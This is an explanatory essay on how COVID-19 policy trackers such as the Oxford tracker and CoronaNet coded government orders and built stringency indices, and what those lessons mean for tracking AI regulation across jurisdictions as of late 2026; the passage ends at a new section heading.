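# Tracking and Comparing AI Rules Across Jurisdictions: Lessons from Pandemic Policy Trackers

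## What a policy tracker is and why AI rules invite one

A policy tracker is a regularly updated dataset that records what governments have decided on a subject, in a form that allows comparison. Comparison is hard without one, because finding out which countries had closed their schools on a given day in 2020 would have meant reading the orders of nearly two hundred governments in their original languages. A tracker's staff read each order once and turn it into a category or a number, so that other people can sort, map and count the results. Trackers compare jurisdictions, which are territories with their own power to make rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union.

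During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams built many such datasets, and researchers used them to estimate which measures had slowed the virus. Governments have since begun to write rules for artificial intelligence, and by December 2026 those rules differed widely between countries and between US states. Like health ministers in 2020, lawmakers deciding what to copy now face many governments trying different things at once, and it is hard to see all of them, let alone tell which ones work.

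### From a government order to an estimate

Building a policy tracker takes several steps. To track school closings, for example, a team first has to decide which cases count. A minister may order schools to close or only recommend it, one province may close its schools while the rest of the country keeps them open, and universities may shut weeks before primary schools do. Then someone records what the government ordered, where the order applied, when it started and ended, and which document contains it.

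The next step is coding, in which a coder reads the recorded text and gives it a category or a number, following written instructions called a codebook. The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, one of the largest of its kind, scores a set of policy areas, called indicators. One of these is school closing, which was coded from 0, for schools open much as before the pandemic, to 3, for no face-to-face teaching at any level (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, 2023).

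Many users want a single figure for how much a government was doing overall, so teams often combine several indicators into a composite index. The codes also have to be checked, and one common test is intercoder agreement, which measures how often two people who code the same policies independently give them the same codes. Finally, analysts link the codes to outcomes. For example, they compare the dates and strictness of school closings with the number of new infections and try to work out whether the closings affected infections.

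A team can stop before coding the documents, because a dated list of orders with a copy of each one already helps an official who wants to see how a neighboring country worded its orders. But early choices limit what the data can show later. If the definition leaves out recommendations, for example, no later calculation can show what recommendations achieved.

### How the pandemic produced trackers in bulk

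According to Hale and colleagues, no system was in place to track government responses when COVID-19 emerged. Within months there were too many trackers for most users to navigate, and another Oxford group, in the Department of Social Policy and Intervention, started a directory of them called the Oxford Supertracker. The group's *How global are COVID-19 policy trackers?* counted 126 policy trackers and 21 surveys of public attitudes and behavior as of 31 August 2020. The true number was higher because the directory covered only sources in English.

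About two-thirds of the 126 trackers had a global scope, although many of those skipped some countries or covered only a group such as the G20. About 15 percent covered one world region, and 25 trackers covered a single country, most often the United States. Universities and networks of scientists produced more than a third of the trackers, and international organizations produced about a quarter. The rest came from NGOs, think tanks, companies and a few government agencies.

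The trackers listed in the Oxford Supertracker's *Policy Trackers* directory varied widely. The CoronaNet research project had about 40,000 entries on government announcements and measures around the world. A group of US researchers kept a database of the dates on which each American state changed its policies. The accounting firm EY followed immigration rules. A tracker of county-level orders from Stanford and the University of Virginia covered only about two months, from 11 March to 15 May 2020. The trackers also overlapped enough that the World Health Organization began merging its own records with those of six other bodies, including Oxford.

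By 2023 Hale and colleagues put the number of trackers of public health and social measures at more than 40. The Supertracker's total of 126 is higher because the directory also included trackers of economic and social policy, and some that followed people's movements rather than government orders. The Oxford tracker was among the few to cover most of the world for the whole period, with data on 185 countries and territories for every day from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022.

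All these teams had the advantage that, although governments differed in which measures they adopted and how fast, they were choosing from a fairly short list. They closed schools and workplaces, limited gatherings, restricted travel, paid people to stay at home and, later, organized vaccination. Coders in different countries were therefore looking for the same kinds of measures.

### AI rules in December 2026

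The list is longer for AI, and governments disagree on what they are regulating. Some rules apply to a use, such as hiring; some to a product, such as a chatbot; and some to the underlying model.

The European Union has written the broadest statute, the AI Act, published in July 2024. It divides AI systems into four levels of risk, as the European Commission sets out in *AI Act*. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and treats uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding on loans as high-risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which firms build into many products.

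The EU's AI Act applies in stages, so whether Europe regulates AI depends on the date. Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began to enforce the Act, and chatbots had to start telling users they were dealing with a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Some rules for high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027 and the last in August 2028, according to the timeline in the European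 Parliament's *AI Act*. EU lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late.

The United States has no comparable federal law. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that Congress had stalled on the subject as of June 2026. The states went ahead against the wishes of the White House, which wants Congress to preempt many of their laws, or displace them with federal law. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 159 state AI laws from 46 states in 2025 and another 109 from 29 states in the first half of 2026. Most of the activity he describes is narrow, such as rules for health insurers that use AI, software that adjusts prices, and chatbots that act as companions. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have fared badly. Colorado enacted one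 in 2024 but cut it back heavily in 2026.

Three states have gone further and regulated frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the consultancy KPMG. Both require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

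China regulates AI largely through separate measures for particular services and has no general AI statute. Its rules for generative AI services open to the public took effect in August 2023, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content. South Korea has a framework law, in force since January 2026, that sets duties for "high-impact" systems. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI research and use and sets no fines.

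Many other governments have written AI policies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that carry weight in AI policy but host no frontier developer. It looked for four kinds of provision, meaning a single clause that creates a duty, ban, power or right: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions of at least three kinds. However, only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The paper says these governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". This matters when comparing countries, because two can both have an entry under "incident reporting" when one has a statute and the other a strategy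 document.

### Why the differences are useful

Differing rules are a nuisance for a company that offers the same chatbot everywhere, but to a researcher they look like a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control, such as a border or a starting date, determines whom a rule reaches, whereas in a clinical trial the experimenter decides who gets the drug, usually by lot. The researcher then compares the people the rule reached with those it did not. The pandemic created thousands of opportunities for such comparisons because neighboring governments often took the same step on different days.

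American chatbot laws are probably the clearest example in AI. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies twelve states with laws meant to reduce the risks of companion chatbots, especially for minors. By September 2026 the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. The other nine states' laws start in 2027, and most states have none. Much the same products are available in every state, so if the laws have any effect, it should appear first in those three states, then in the nine, and last or never in the rest. The trade publication Built In calls the state legislatures "ad hoc laboratories for AI policy". The comparison is only partly right, because legislatures have reasons for passing laws and the laws aren't assigned to states at random.

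The twelve laws also show why the first step in the chain, deciding what counts, matters for AI. Babwah Brennen counted 14 chatbot laws from the first half of 2026, in addition to the two that California and New York had enacted the year before. He included "similar" laws as well as those on companion chatbots, which probably explains much of the gap between his count and the twelve.

### Two questions

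A tracker may serve to answer two different questions. One is what governments have done. The other is what difference it made.

The first question is descriptive, and a careful record is enough to answer it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) is one such record. The nonprofit's staff follow chatbot bills through Congress and the state legislatures, sort their main provisions and update the list every Thursday. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital rules worldwide, has more than one entry for the EU's newest ban, on nudification apps. One entry, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including measures prohibiting nudification apps*, lists 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment containing the ban enters into force. Another, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, lists 2 December as the date the ban starts to apply.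 Someone checking what was illegal in Europe in October needs the second date, because the ban did not yet apply then.

A descriptive record can also help explain why governments acted as they did. Babwah Brennen used his counts to examine whether federal pressure had deterred states from passing AI laws. Only 29 states had passed AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 by July 2025, which fits that idea. But he found no simple pattern in which states held back, since 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

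The second question is one of evaluation, and a list of laws alone cannot answer it. It requires a measure of what the rule was meant to change and a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the rule. In the pandemic, the obvious measures were infections and deaths, which many governments published daily. For a chatbot law, the equivalent might be how often chatbots send minors sexual content or respond badly to users who talk of self-harm, but legislatures do not publish those figures alongside their statutes. A team could code every clause of the twelve chatbot laws correctly and still be unable to tell a legislator in a thirteenth state whether the laws have made children safer.

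## How pandemic trackers turned government orders into data

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (OxCGRT) is a good example of how orders become data because its team published the whole codebook along with the results. The data cover 185 countries and territories, plus 210 states, provinces, cities and other smaller jurisdictions in eight countries. According to Hale and colleagues, more than 1,500 trained volunteers entered over 8 million data points.

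Each data point belongs to one of 25 indicators. Eight concern closures and limits on movement, eight concern health measures such as testing and masks, four concern economic support and four concern vaccination. The last is a free-text field for measures that fit nowhere else. Sixteen indicators, including school closing, use an ordinal scale, whose steps are ranked but not necessarily equally far apart. The team began in March 2020 with seven indicators and added more as governments introduced new kinds of measures. It did not add one for masks until October 2020, because few governments had a mask policy in the first months.

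### From announcement to data point

Suppose a government announced on a Thursday in 2020 that all schools and universities would close the following Monday. In the first months of the Oxford project, volunteers updated the data twice a week, but the team could not keep up that pace. Later, each volunteer looked after four to six jurisdictions and updated one or two of them a week, and the project's managers gave priority to places whose data had fallen behind. The school order might therefore wait several days before a volunteer read it.

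That coder had worked through training slides and videos, taken a short test and joined a weekly meeting where volunteers settled difficult cases. Many coders knew the country they covered and its language. The team could work in 88 languages when it had about 400 members, according to Hale, Angrist and colleagues in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*.

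The coder searched government websites and news reports, found the order and entered a 3, the code for closing schools at every level. They added a flag showing that the order covered the whole country. Oxford's coders counted a policy from the day it took effect, so they dated the entry from Monday and left the codes for Thursday to Sunday unchanged. They also wrote a note explaining the choice and linked to a permanently archived copy of the source.

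The archived copy mattered because governments kept overwriting their own web pages. *A structured open dataset of government interventions in response to COVID-19* (Desvars-Larrive, Dervic and colleagues, 2020), which describes another tracker, reports that several health agencies replaced old rules with the latest ones, so a coder who arrived late might not find the earlier version. Saving only ordinary links caused problems later. *Harmonizing government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2024), an effort to merge the data of eight trackers, found that many original sources had disappeared.

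The Oxford data refreshed every hour, so each new code went public before a second person had looked at it. The project's internal system labeled it "provisional". Managers quickly checked for gross errors, such as an accidentally deleted column, and then a reviewer compared the entry with its source and either confirmed it or passed it on for a decision. The reviewers never fully caught up, and by the end they had checked about two-thirds of the data points. The team accepted the risk of errors because the virus spread so quickly that late data would have been of little use.

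This work took a great deal of unpaid labor. The Oxford team relied on volunteers, and wrote early in the project that purely automated methods had not given them comparable results. *Capturing the COVID-19 Crisis through Public Health and Social Measures Data Science* (Cheng, Desvars-Larrive et al., 2022) reports a survey of trackers in which only about 10 percent of data collectors were paid. Most of the rest were students, whose free time varied with the academic year.

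### When a school counted as closed

The school scale has four steps:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No measures; schools run much as before the pandemic |
| 1 | The government recommends closing, or all schools are open with significant changes |
| 2 | The government requires some levels or types of school to close, such as high schools only |
| 3 | The government requires all levels to close |
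| Blank | No data |

School systems rarely fit the four-step scale neatly, so the codebook lists rules for specific cases. Schools counted as closed if they taught only online or admitted only the children of essential workers. A single one-hour exam did not change the code, but exams spread over several days lowered it from 3 to 2. Summer classes run by schools counted as schooling, but recreational camps did not. Nurseries were coded under workplaces rather than schools.

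If a school closure ran into the holidays, coders kept the same code until pupils came back. A long run of 3s can therefore include weeks when there would have been no lessons anyway. Estimates of what closing schools achieved need to allow for those weeks, because the order had little effect then.

Coders sometimes went by an order's effect rather than its wording. If a government said schools could open but its other rules made opening impossible, coders recorded a full closure. Where school districts decided for themselves, coders usually marked a closure as covering only part of the jurisdiction, since they could seldom be sure that every school had shut.

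Code 1 covers two different situations. Until November 2020 it meant only that the government recommended closing schools. The team then widened it to include schools that were open with significant changes, such as smaller classes or regular testing, and edited the earlier entries to match. A researcher who wants to evaluate either policy now has to read the notes to learn whether a government advised schools to close or kept them open with precautions. Hale and colleagues also warn that the choice between 0 and 1 often depended on a coder's judgment. For example, a requirement to keep pupils apart was a 1, while a recommendation to wear masks left the code at 0.

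A 0 means that the team searched and found no measure, while a blank means that it had no data. Without that distinction, a country that nobody had researched would look the same as one that had chosen to do nothing.

### One code for a whole country

Countries often had several policies at once, and Oxford's coders had to record the strictest one in force anywhere in the jurisdiction. If one city was under lockdown and the rest of the country was not, they recorded the lockdown and set the flag to "targeted" instead of "general" to show that it covered only part of the territory.

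The team did this because strict local measures tend to appear where the outbreak is, so recording them may help people who study the spread of disease. The drawback is that the data describes the country as a whole less accurately. A large country with one strict province and thirty relaxed ones gets a high code. The flag shows that the lockdown was local, but no other number records the rules in the other provinces.

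For international travel, income support, debt relief, testing and vaccine delivery, coders did the reverse and recorded the level that held everywhere in the jurisdiction. If a few cities paid people who had lost their jobs and the national government did not, income support stayed at 0. For vaccination, the older indicator required a vaccine to be available across the whole jurisdiction, but under a later one a group counted as eligible as soon as any part of the country was vaccinating it.

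The team's remedy for large countries was to code their parts separately, so it had to decide which governments' policies to record for each part. It published versions of the data under three labels. TOTAL covers every policy that applied to residents, whichever government made it. GOV covers only the policies of one level of government. WIDE covers the policies of that level and the levels below it. For New South Wales in Australia, TOTAL includes orders from the federal government, the state and the city of Sydney. WIDE drops the federal orders, and GOV keeps only the state's own.

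Users who picked the wrong version of the data could be badly misled. In August 2020 Oklahoma was not recommending that any business close, yet the main file gives the state a 1 for workplace closing because it uses TOTAL, which includes federal policy. The team's rule was to replace a state's code with the federal one wherever a federal measure covered the whole country and was at least as strict as the state's own. The resulting number is suitable for studying the policies Oklahomans lived under, but not for studying what Oklahoma's government chose.

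The labels also let researchers compare levels of government. In the United States, federal measures alone score well below the country as a whole, and Hale and colleagues conclude that states and cities made most of the country's COVID-19 policy. Part of the gap probably comes from the strictest-policy rule, because a single strict state can raise the national code. A tracker of AI rules would need similar labels. The EU's AI Act binds a company in Germany whatever the German parliament has passed, so a record of German statutes alone would miss most of that company's duties.

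### Days and events

Oxford's unit of data is the jurisdiction-day, a record of which policy was in force in one place on one day. *Response2covid19, a dataset of governments’ responses to COVID-19 all around the world* (Porcher, 2020) is a simpler daily dataset that marks each measure as present, partial or absent. Porcher entered France's first national lockdown, which began on 17 March 2020 and ended on 11 May, as one line of computer code that set every day through 10 May to "strict", so a single decision became 55 daily values.

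The other common unit is the event record, which describes one policy decision, ideally with its start and end dates. The largest tracker of this kind was CoronaNet, with more than 180,000 entries by 2024. That total isn't directly comparable with Oxford's 8 million data points, because a two-month school closure is one entry in CoronaNet and about sixty data points in Oxford's tracker.

Daily policy codes make it easier to estimate the effects of policies, because researchers can match them by date with daily data on cases, deaths and mobile phone movements. The daily format also suited measures that might never have become formal orders, such as an announcement limiting travel over a public holiday. But daily codes do not identify the decisions behind them. If a government let one closure order lapse and issued an equally strict one the same day, the code would not change. Anyone studying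 how governments make decisions would have to find the new order in the notes.

CoronaNet recorded each policy as an event, noting which level of government acted, what it did, which area and which people or goods it targeted, whether the measure was mandatory or voluntary, and when it applied. Coders sorted policies into more than 100 subcategories and linked each update to the original policy, so a user can follow an order through its extensions and amendments. This detail takes longer to collect, and someone has to convert the events into daily values before a statistician can use them.

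That conversion depends on end dates, which were often missing. In the summer of 2020, Desvars-Larrive and colleagues reported that only 30 percent of CoronaNet's entries had one. Their own tracker, the Complexity Science Hub COVID-19 Control Strategies List (CCCSL), had no field for end dates, partly because some measures, such as hiring more health workers, have no obvious end. Instead, the team recorded each step in lifting restrictions, such as reopening shops above a certain size, as a new event. A user who wants to know when a closure ended therefore has to find the event that lifted it.

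The CCCSL team, based in Vienna, recorded the most detail. By July 2020 they had recorded 6,068 measures in 56 countries and sorted them into a tree with eight themes, 63 categories, more than 500 subcategories and over 2,000 codes. Travel restrictions alone had seven categories and more than 50 subcategories. Coders proposed new codes when a measure did not fit, and the team merged duplicates and updated the master list daily. This detail lets researchers separate measures that a four-step scale would combine. But many codes apply to very few cases, and some measures happened only once, such as Kazakhstan's deportation of Chinese workers, so their codes cannot be used to compare countries.

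The usefulness of a detailed label also depends on the description behind it. The CoronaNet team began merging the CCCSL data into their own but gave up after estimating that they could use less than half of the entries. Cheng and colleagues cite one entry whose description says only that people returning from ski holidays "should take special care". The source link was dead, so nobody could find out what the government had asked for.

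Trackers sometimes classified the same order differently. If California forbade its residents to leave the state, Oxford's coders would record a restriction on movement within a country. CoronaNet's coders would record a restriction at California's external border, because they classified policies from the perspective of the government that issued them. Oxford also had a separate indicator for protecting elderly people, while CoronaNet treated age as one characteristic of a policy's target. Oxford's approach makes it quick to see how countries protected elderly people, and CoronaNet's makes it easier to see how they protected other groups.

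Some projects stayed closer to the legal text. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 described the legal responses of more than fifty countries, including the kinds of law and the emergency powers that governments used. A lawyer could use it to examine whether a curfew had a proper legal basis, which a code from 0 to 3 cannot show. But Piccoli, Dzankic and colleagues (2022), in *Restricting Human Movement During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, point out that it had no indicators for comparing countries directly. COVID AMP tried to provide both the text and comparable data. *Open data for COVID-19 policy analysis and mapping* describes its dataset of nearly 50,000 measures from 150 countries, each with up to 40 coded characteristics and the original policy text.

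For AI rules, event records seem to be a better starting point than daily codes. Statutes change far less often than lockdowns did, so a daily series would mostly repeat the same values. Statutes also tend to have several important dates, as the EU's ban on nudification apps does. An event record can include all of them, while a daily code has to be based on one. If the dates are complete, a computer can produce the daily series from the event records later.

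### What the codes leave out

In spring 2020 both France and the United Kingdom ordered people to stay at home except for certain purposes, and both got a 2 on Oxford's stay-at-home scale, which runs from 0 to 3. But French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house and British residents did not, as Hale and colleagues themselves note. The form may have discouraged people from going out, or it may have made little difference. Because both orders have the same code, researchers cannot use the codes to find out.

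Other scales hide similar differences. Lebanon allowed cars with odd and even license plates on the road on alternate days. Oxford's codebook gives such a rule a 2 for internal movement, the top of the scale and the same score as a ban on travel between regions. A government that limited indoor venues to 30 percent of capacity, without naming a number of people, got a 0 for restrictions on gatherings. A user comparing a few countries can recover such details from the archived sources and notes, but hardly anyone will read the notes for 185 countries.

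Rules that treated people differently were also hard to code. In November 2021 Austrian authorities ordered unvaccinated people to stay at home while vaccinated people could go out, and no single code describes both groups. In July 2022 the Oxford team split ten indicators into versions for vaccinated and unvaccinated people and added a summary version that follows whichever group is the majority. The summary can therefore change when the vaccination rate passes 50 percent, even if the government did nothing that day. The coders marked such days in the notes, but an automated analysis of the numbers would count them as policy changes.

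The largest gap in the data is what happened after an order took effect. Oxford's coders recorded the official policy even if people ignored it. The code for a workplace closure stayed the same if many employees still went in, and a quarantine for travelers counted whether or not anyone checked on them. The coders did not record firms that sent their staff home without being told to. CoronaNet recorded whether a measure was mandatory and who was supposed to enforce it, but not how many people the police stopped or how many obeyed.

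There were a few exceptions for services that governments provided themselves. Coders could lower the code for testing if reports suggested that a country lacked the capacity to carry out its announced policy. They sometimes did the same for contact tracing when case numbers were high and credible reports described untraced contacts. A vaccination policy counted only once the government had ordered enough doses for about a fifth of the target group and there was evidence that people were receiving them. Coders could check these things at least roughly from public reports, but they had no comparable way to check whether millions of people were staying at home.

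Most AI laws are closer to the stay-at-home order than to the testing program, because they impose duties that companies must carry out themselves. A tracker that followed Oxford's practice would record that California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but not whether any developer had failed to do so.

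## How the codes were combined into one stringency score

Comparing how strictly two countries acted in April 2020 meant weighing a dozen or more codes for each. To make this easier, the Oxford team also published composite indices that run from 0 to 100. The best known is the Stringency Index, which covers the eight indicators on closures and movement plus public information campaigns. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?*, a guide to the charts where many people saw the index, describes it as the mean of these nine scores, with 100 as the strictest possible response.

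### Scoring one indicator

The scales have different lengths. The one for schools stops at 3 and the one for public events at 2, so the team first converts each code into a score between 0 and 100. Hale and colleagues give this formula:

I = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

- I is the indicator's score on a given day.
- v is the code that the coder entered.
- N is the highest code on the scale.
- F is 1 if the indicator has a flag for geographic reach and 0 if it has none.
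- f is the flag itself: 1 for a general policy and 0 for a targeted one.

The team subtracts half a point from the code if the policy covers only part of the jurisdiction, then converts the result into a percentage of the highest possible code. A code of 0 always scores 0.

School closing has N = 3 and F = 1. A government that closes some types of school (code 2) nationwide gets 100 × 2 / 3, or 66.7. If the order covers only one region, the score is 100 × 1.5 / 3, or 50. If one region closes all its schools, the code is 3 and the score is 100 × 2.5 / 3, or 83.3, even if every school elsewhere is open, because Oxford's coders recorded the strictest policy in force anywhere. A country that closes all schools in one region therefore scores higher on this measure than a country that closes only its high schools, nationwide.

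The main text of the 2023 working paper by Hale and colleagues wrongly subtracts the half-point from general policies. The 2021 article and the formula in the working paper's appendix correctly subtract it from targeted ones.

The team also kept a "legacy" index that imitates its first formula from March 2020, 100 × (v + f) / (N + 1). Under that formula, closing some schools nationwide and closing all schools in one region both score 75.

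### Averaging nine scores

The Stringency Index is the plain average of the nine indicator scores. The working paper's example is an unnamed country on a single day:

| Indicator | Code | Top code | Reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closing | 2 | 3 | General | 66.7 |
| Workplace closing | 0 | 3 | – | 0 |
| Public events | 2 | 2 | Targeted | 75 |
| Gatherings | 2 | 4 | Targeted | 37.5 |
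| Public transport | 0 | 2 | – | 0 |
| Staying at home | 1 | 3 | Targeted | 16.7 |
| Internal movement | 1 | 2 | General | 50 |
| International travel | 3 | 4 | No flag | 75 |
| Public information campaigns | 2 | 2 | Targeted | 75 |
| **Stringency Index** | | | | **44.0** |

The team published three other indices, and the same country on the same day scores differently on each. It scores 52.9 on the Containment and Health Index, which adds testing, contact tracing, masks, vaccination and the protection of elderly people. It scores 57.2 on the Government Response Index, which also includes economic support, and 87.5 on the Economic Support Index, which uses only income support and debt relief.

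### What the average assumes

Every indicator has the same weight and can add at most 11.1 points, so a full public information campaign adds as much as the strictest stay-at-home order. Because the scales differ in length, one step adds 5.6 points on a scale that ends at 2 but 2.8 on a scale that ends at 4.

The team assumes that the steps within each scale are equal. On the school scale, moving from 1 (recommended closure) to 2 (partial closure) adds as much to the score as moving from 2 to 3 (full closure). The scales are only ordinal, and Hale and colleagues call equal steps a strong assumption, but averaging the codes requires assuming some distance between the steps.

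The half-point deduction for targeted policies also acts as a weight, because it removes more points from indicators with shorter scales. A sociologist's blog post, *Does the US have too stringent a lockdown policy* (2020), calculated the effect for the United States after the economist Phil Magness used a chart of the index to argue that American policy was much like Europe's. For most of the lockdown period, the country had the top code, flagged as targeted, for workplaces, public events and gatherings. The deduction lowered its scores by 17 points on workplaces, 25 on events and 13 on gatherings. Only 13 percent of its recorded policies were general, compared with 49 percent in Germany and at least 77 percent in the other countries on the chart. The deduction is also the same whether a rule covers one state or forty-nine.

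The index counts missing data as zero, so a blank and a 0 affect it the same way, although the codebook distinguishes them. If nobody had coded international travel for the country in the table, its index would drop from 44.0 to 35.6. Averaging the eight remaining indicators instead would give 40.1. Hale and colleagues call their choice conservative and admit that it "punishes" countries with less information, but they did not want to generalize from a few indicators. They published no regular index value when too much was missing. A low score can still mean either that a government did little or that its coder had fallen behind.

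### Would other weights have changed the scores?

The team defends the plain average mainly for its transparency, since anyone with the codes can recompute the index by hand and see which policy changed it. Hale and colleagues designed the indices as simple summaries and urge researchers to choose indicators and weights that suit their own questions. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Responses in Nursing Homes*, a study of four European countries, followed this approach, adding the indicators for testing and for protecting elderly people and dropping those for stay-at-home orders and information campaigns.

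Hale and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated method would give different results. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that education researchers use to estimate students' ability from their test answers. Such a model estimates how hard each question is and, in many versions, how well it separates strong students from weak ones. Two students with seven right answers out of ten can then get different scores if one of them solved harder questions. Hale and colleagues treated governments as students and policies as questions. In such a model, a measure that only the strictest governments took is stronger evidence of strictness than one that nearly all of them took, and the steps on a scale need not be equal. The model's scores correlated with the plain average at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

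They wrote that this result "reinforces the validity of our approach", but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the indicators are internally consistent. Both sets of scores come from the same codes, so a coder's error or the strictest-region rule affects both. Most governments also tightened nearly everything within the same two weeks of March 2020, and when indicators rise together, almost any sensible weights produce nearly the same total. Testing validity, meaning whether the score measures how strict the rules really were, requires evidence from outside the codes.

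A high correlation between an index and an item-response version of itself does not establish that the index is valid, because two indexes can both have one and still rank countries differently. *Protective Policy Index (PPI) global dataset of origins and stringency* (Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2022) presents an index based on independent coding of policies in 81 countries. Like Oxford's index, it correlates at about 0.98 with an item-response version of itself. The two indexes correlate with each other at 0.855 over all the days that both cover, but on 24 April 2020 alone the correlation is 0.569 for countries and 0.213 for American states. The correlation over all days is high mostly because scores everywhere rose from near zero in January to a peak in spring. The correlation for states is probably low partly because Oxford's scores varied less from state to state on that day.

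The two indices differ partly because they treat regions differently. Shvetsova and colleagues scored every region separately, using the stricter of its national and regional rules, and then averaged the scores, weighted by population. If a region with a tenth of the population closes all its schools and the rest of the country does nothing, this method gives a school score of 10 out of 100, while Oxford's gives 83.3.

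Shvetsova and colleagues also weighted measures by how well they expected them to work, based on earlier epidemics. Their first set of weights, for early 2020, gave border closures 22.5 percent of the index and masks 5 percent. Guidance then changed, and the World Health Organization recommended masks in June. The second set cut border closures to 11 percent and raised masks to 8.2 percent. The researchers say they assigned the weights reasonably but do not claim they are accurate, and they published the components so others could change the weights.

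For AI rules, the weights would be even harder to justify. Someone combining a ban on social scoring with a duty to label chatbots would have no past evidence comparable to that from earlier epidemics. Published rankings of countries on AI face the same difficulty.

### Letting a model set the weights

Statisticians disagree about whether plain sums are good enough. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding up items is a statistical model with strict constraints, and that researchers have to justify it like any other. Widaman and Revelle, in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, reject that claim and hold that a sum can be sound if the items all measure one thing. McNeish's reply, *Psychometric properties of sum scores and factor scores differ*, argues that the two kinds of score have different properties even when they correlate at 0.98, the figure Oxford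 reported. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom defend sums in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, saying that different methods often produce similar results and that sums are easier to communicate.

All of them write about psychological tests, where it makes sense that a student's ability produces the answers. It is less clear that governments have a hidden level of strictness that produces their policies. For example, a finance ministry may resist closing shops while the interior ministry is eager to close borders. If strictness is only a name for the policies taken together, the right weights cannot be found from the data, and someone has to choose them according to what the index is for.

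Models that estimate a hidden quantity can also make comparisons between countries harder to interpret. CoronaNet's index used item response theory to estimate each government's willingness to act, adjusted for what other governments were doing at the time. Hale and colleagues point out that the United States and Nigeria both closed primary schools in March 2020. The United States did so a few weeks earlier and scored a full standard deviation higher. The CoronaNet and Oxford indices correlate at 0.85 on average within a single country over time, but at 0.275 across countries. Either index is therefore a fair guide to when a government tightened or relaxed its rules, but a much weaker guide to which of two governments was stricter.

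The CoronaNet and Oxford teams later developed an alternative together. Kubinec, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *Statistically Validated Indices for COVID-19 Public Health Policies*, combined both datasets in one model and estimated six indices instead of one: social distancing, schools, businesses, masks, health monitoring and health resources. The separate indices showed differences that a single score would have hidden. For example, business and distancing restrictions were associated with lower general anxiety, but the association was much weaker for school restrictions. The work appeared as a journal article, *Cross-National Measures of the Intensity of COVID-19 Public Health Policies*, in 2025. Unlike the plain average, this kind of model also estimates how uncertain each score is. *How to Estimate Models with Measurement Error for our COVID-19 Indices* (Kubinec, 2021) shows researchers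 how to carry that uncertainty into their own analyses.

### Equal scores, different policies

Suppose one country closes all its schools and all but essential workplaces, and orders people to stay at home under the strictest rule on the scale. Another cancels public events, shuts its borders completely and runs a full information campaign. Each has the top score on three indicators and 0 on the other six, so both have a Stringency Index of 33.3, even though people in the second country go to work and school as usual.

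One score can also cover two groups under different rules. In France, the index for unvaccinated people was at one point 51.85 points above the index for vaccinated people, the widest gap in Europe. The team's headline figure averages the two indices, weighted by the share of people vaccinated. Like the summary codes, it could therefore change without any new policy.

Hale and colleagues caution users against reading much into single-digit changes in the index. When an order to close all schools spreads from one region to the whole country, the index rises by only 1.9 points, although millions more children may be at home. A small difference in coverage can just as easily cause a change of that size.

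They also warn about measurement bias, which arises when an index leaves out something connected with the outcome. *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a study of Europe, notes that the Stringency Index does not include masks. When a government reopens shops and requires masks on the same day, its index falls. If infections stay level, an analyst with only the index might conclude that closing the shops had achieved nothing, when masks may have made up the difference.

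Some evidence from outside the codes supports the index. Hale and colleagues compared it with Google's data on phone users' movements and found that people spent more time at home, and less in shops and workplaces, when a country's score was higher. The link was weakest for the Stringency Index and strongest for the broader Government Response Index. The team calls these associations only suggestive. Governments often acted when the news was frightening, and frightening news also keeps people at home without an order.

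Most early studies used a combined score, partly because governments imposed so many measures within days of each other in early 2020 that it was hard to separate the effect of any one of them. A combined score also limits the error when a coder misreads one policy.

Critics object most strongly when people use such scores to rank countries. CIPS's *COVID-19 Lays Bare the Pseudo-Science of the Index Industry*, a commentary on indices in general, argues that they put precise numbers on vague ideas, use weights with little scientific basis and sort countries into heroes and villains. The Oxford team did not intend its indices to be used for ranking. Hale and colleagues say they do not measure whether a response was appropriate or effective, and that anyone studying a particular country should work from its actual policies.

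## How far coders and trackers agreed

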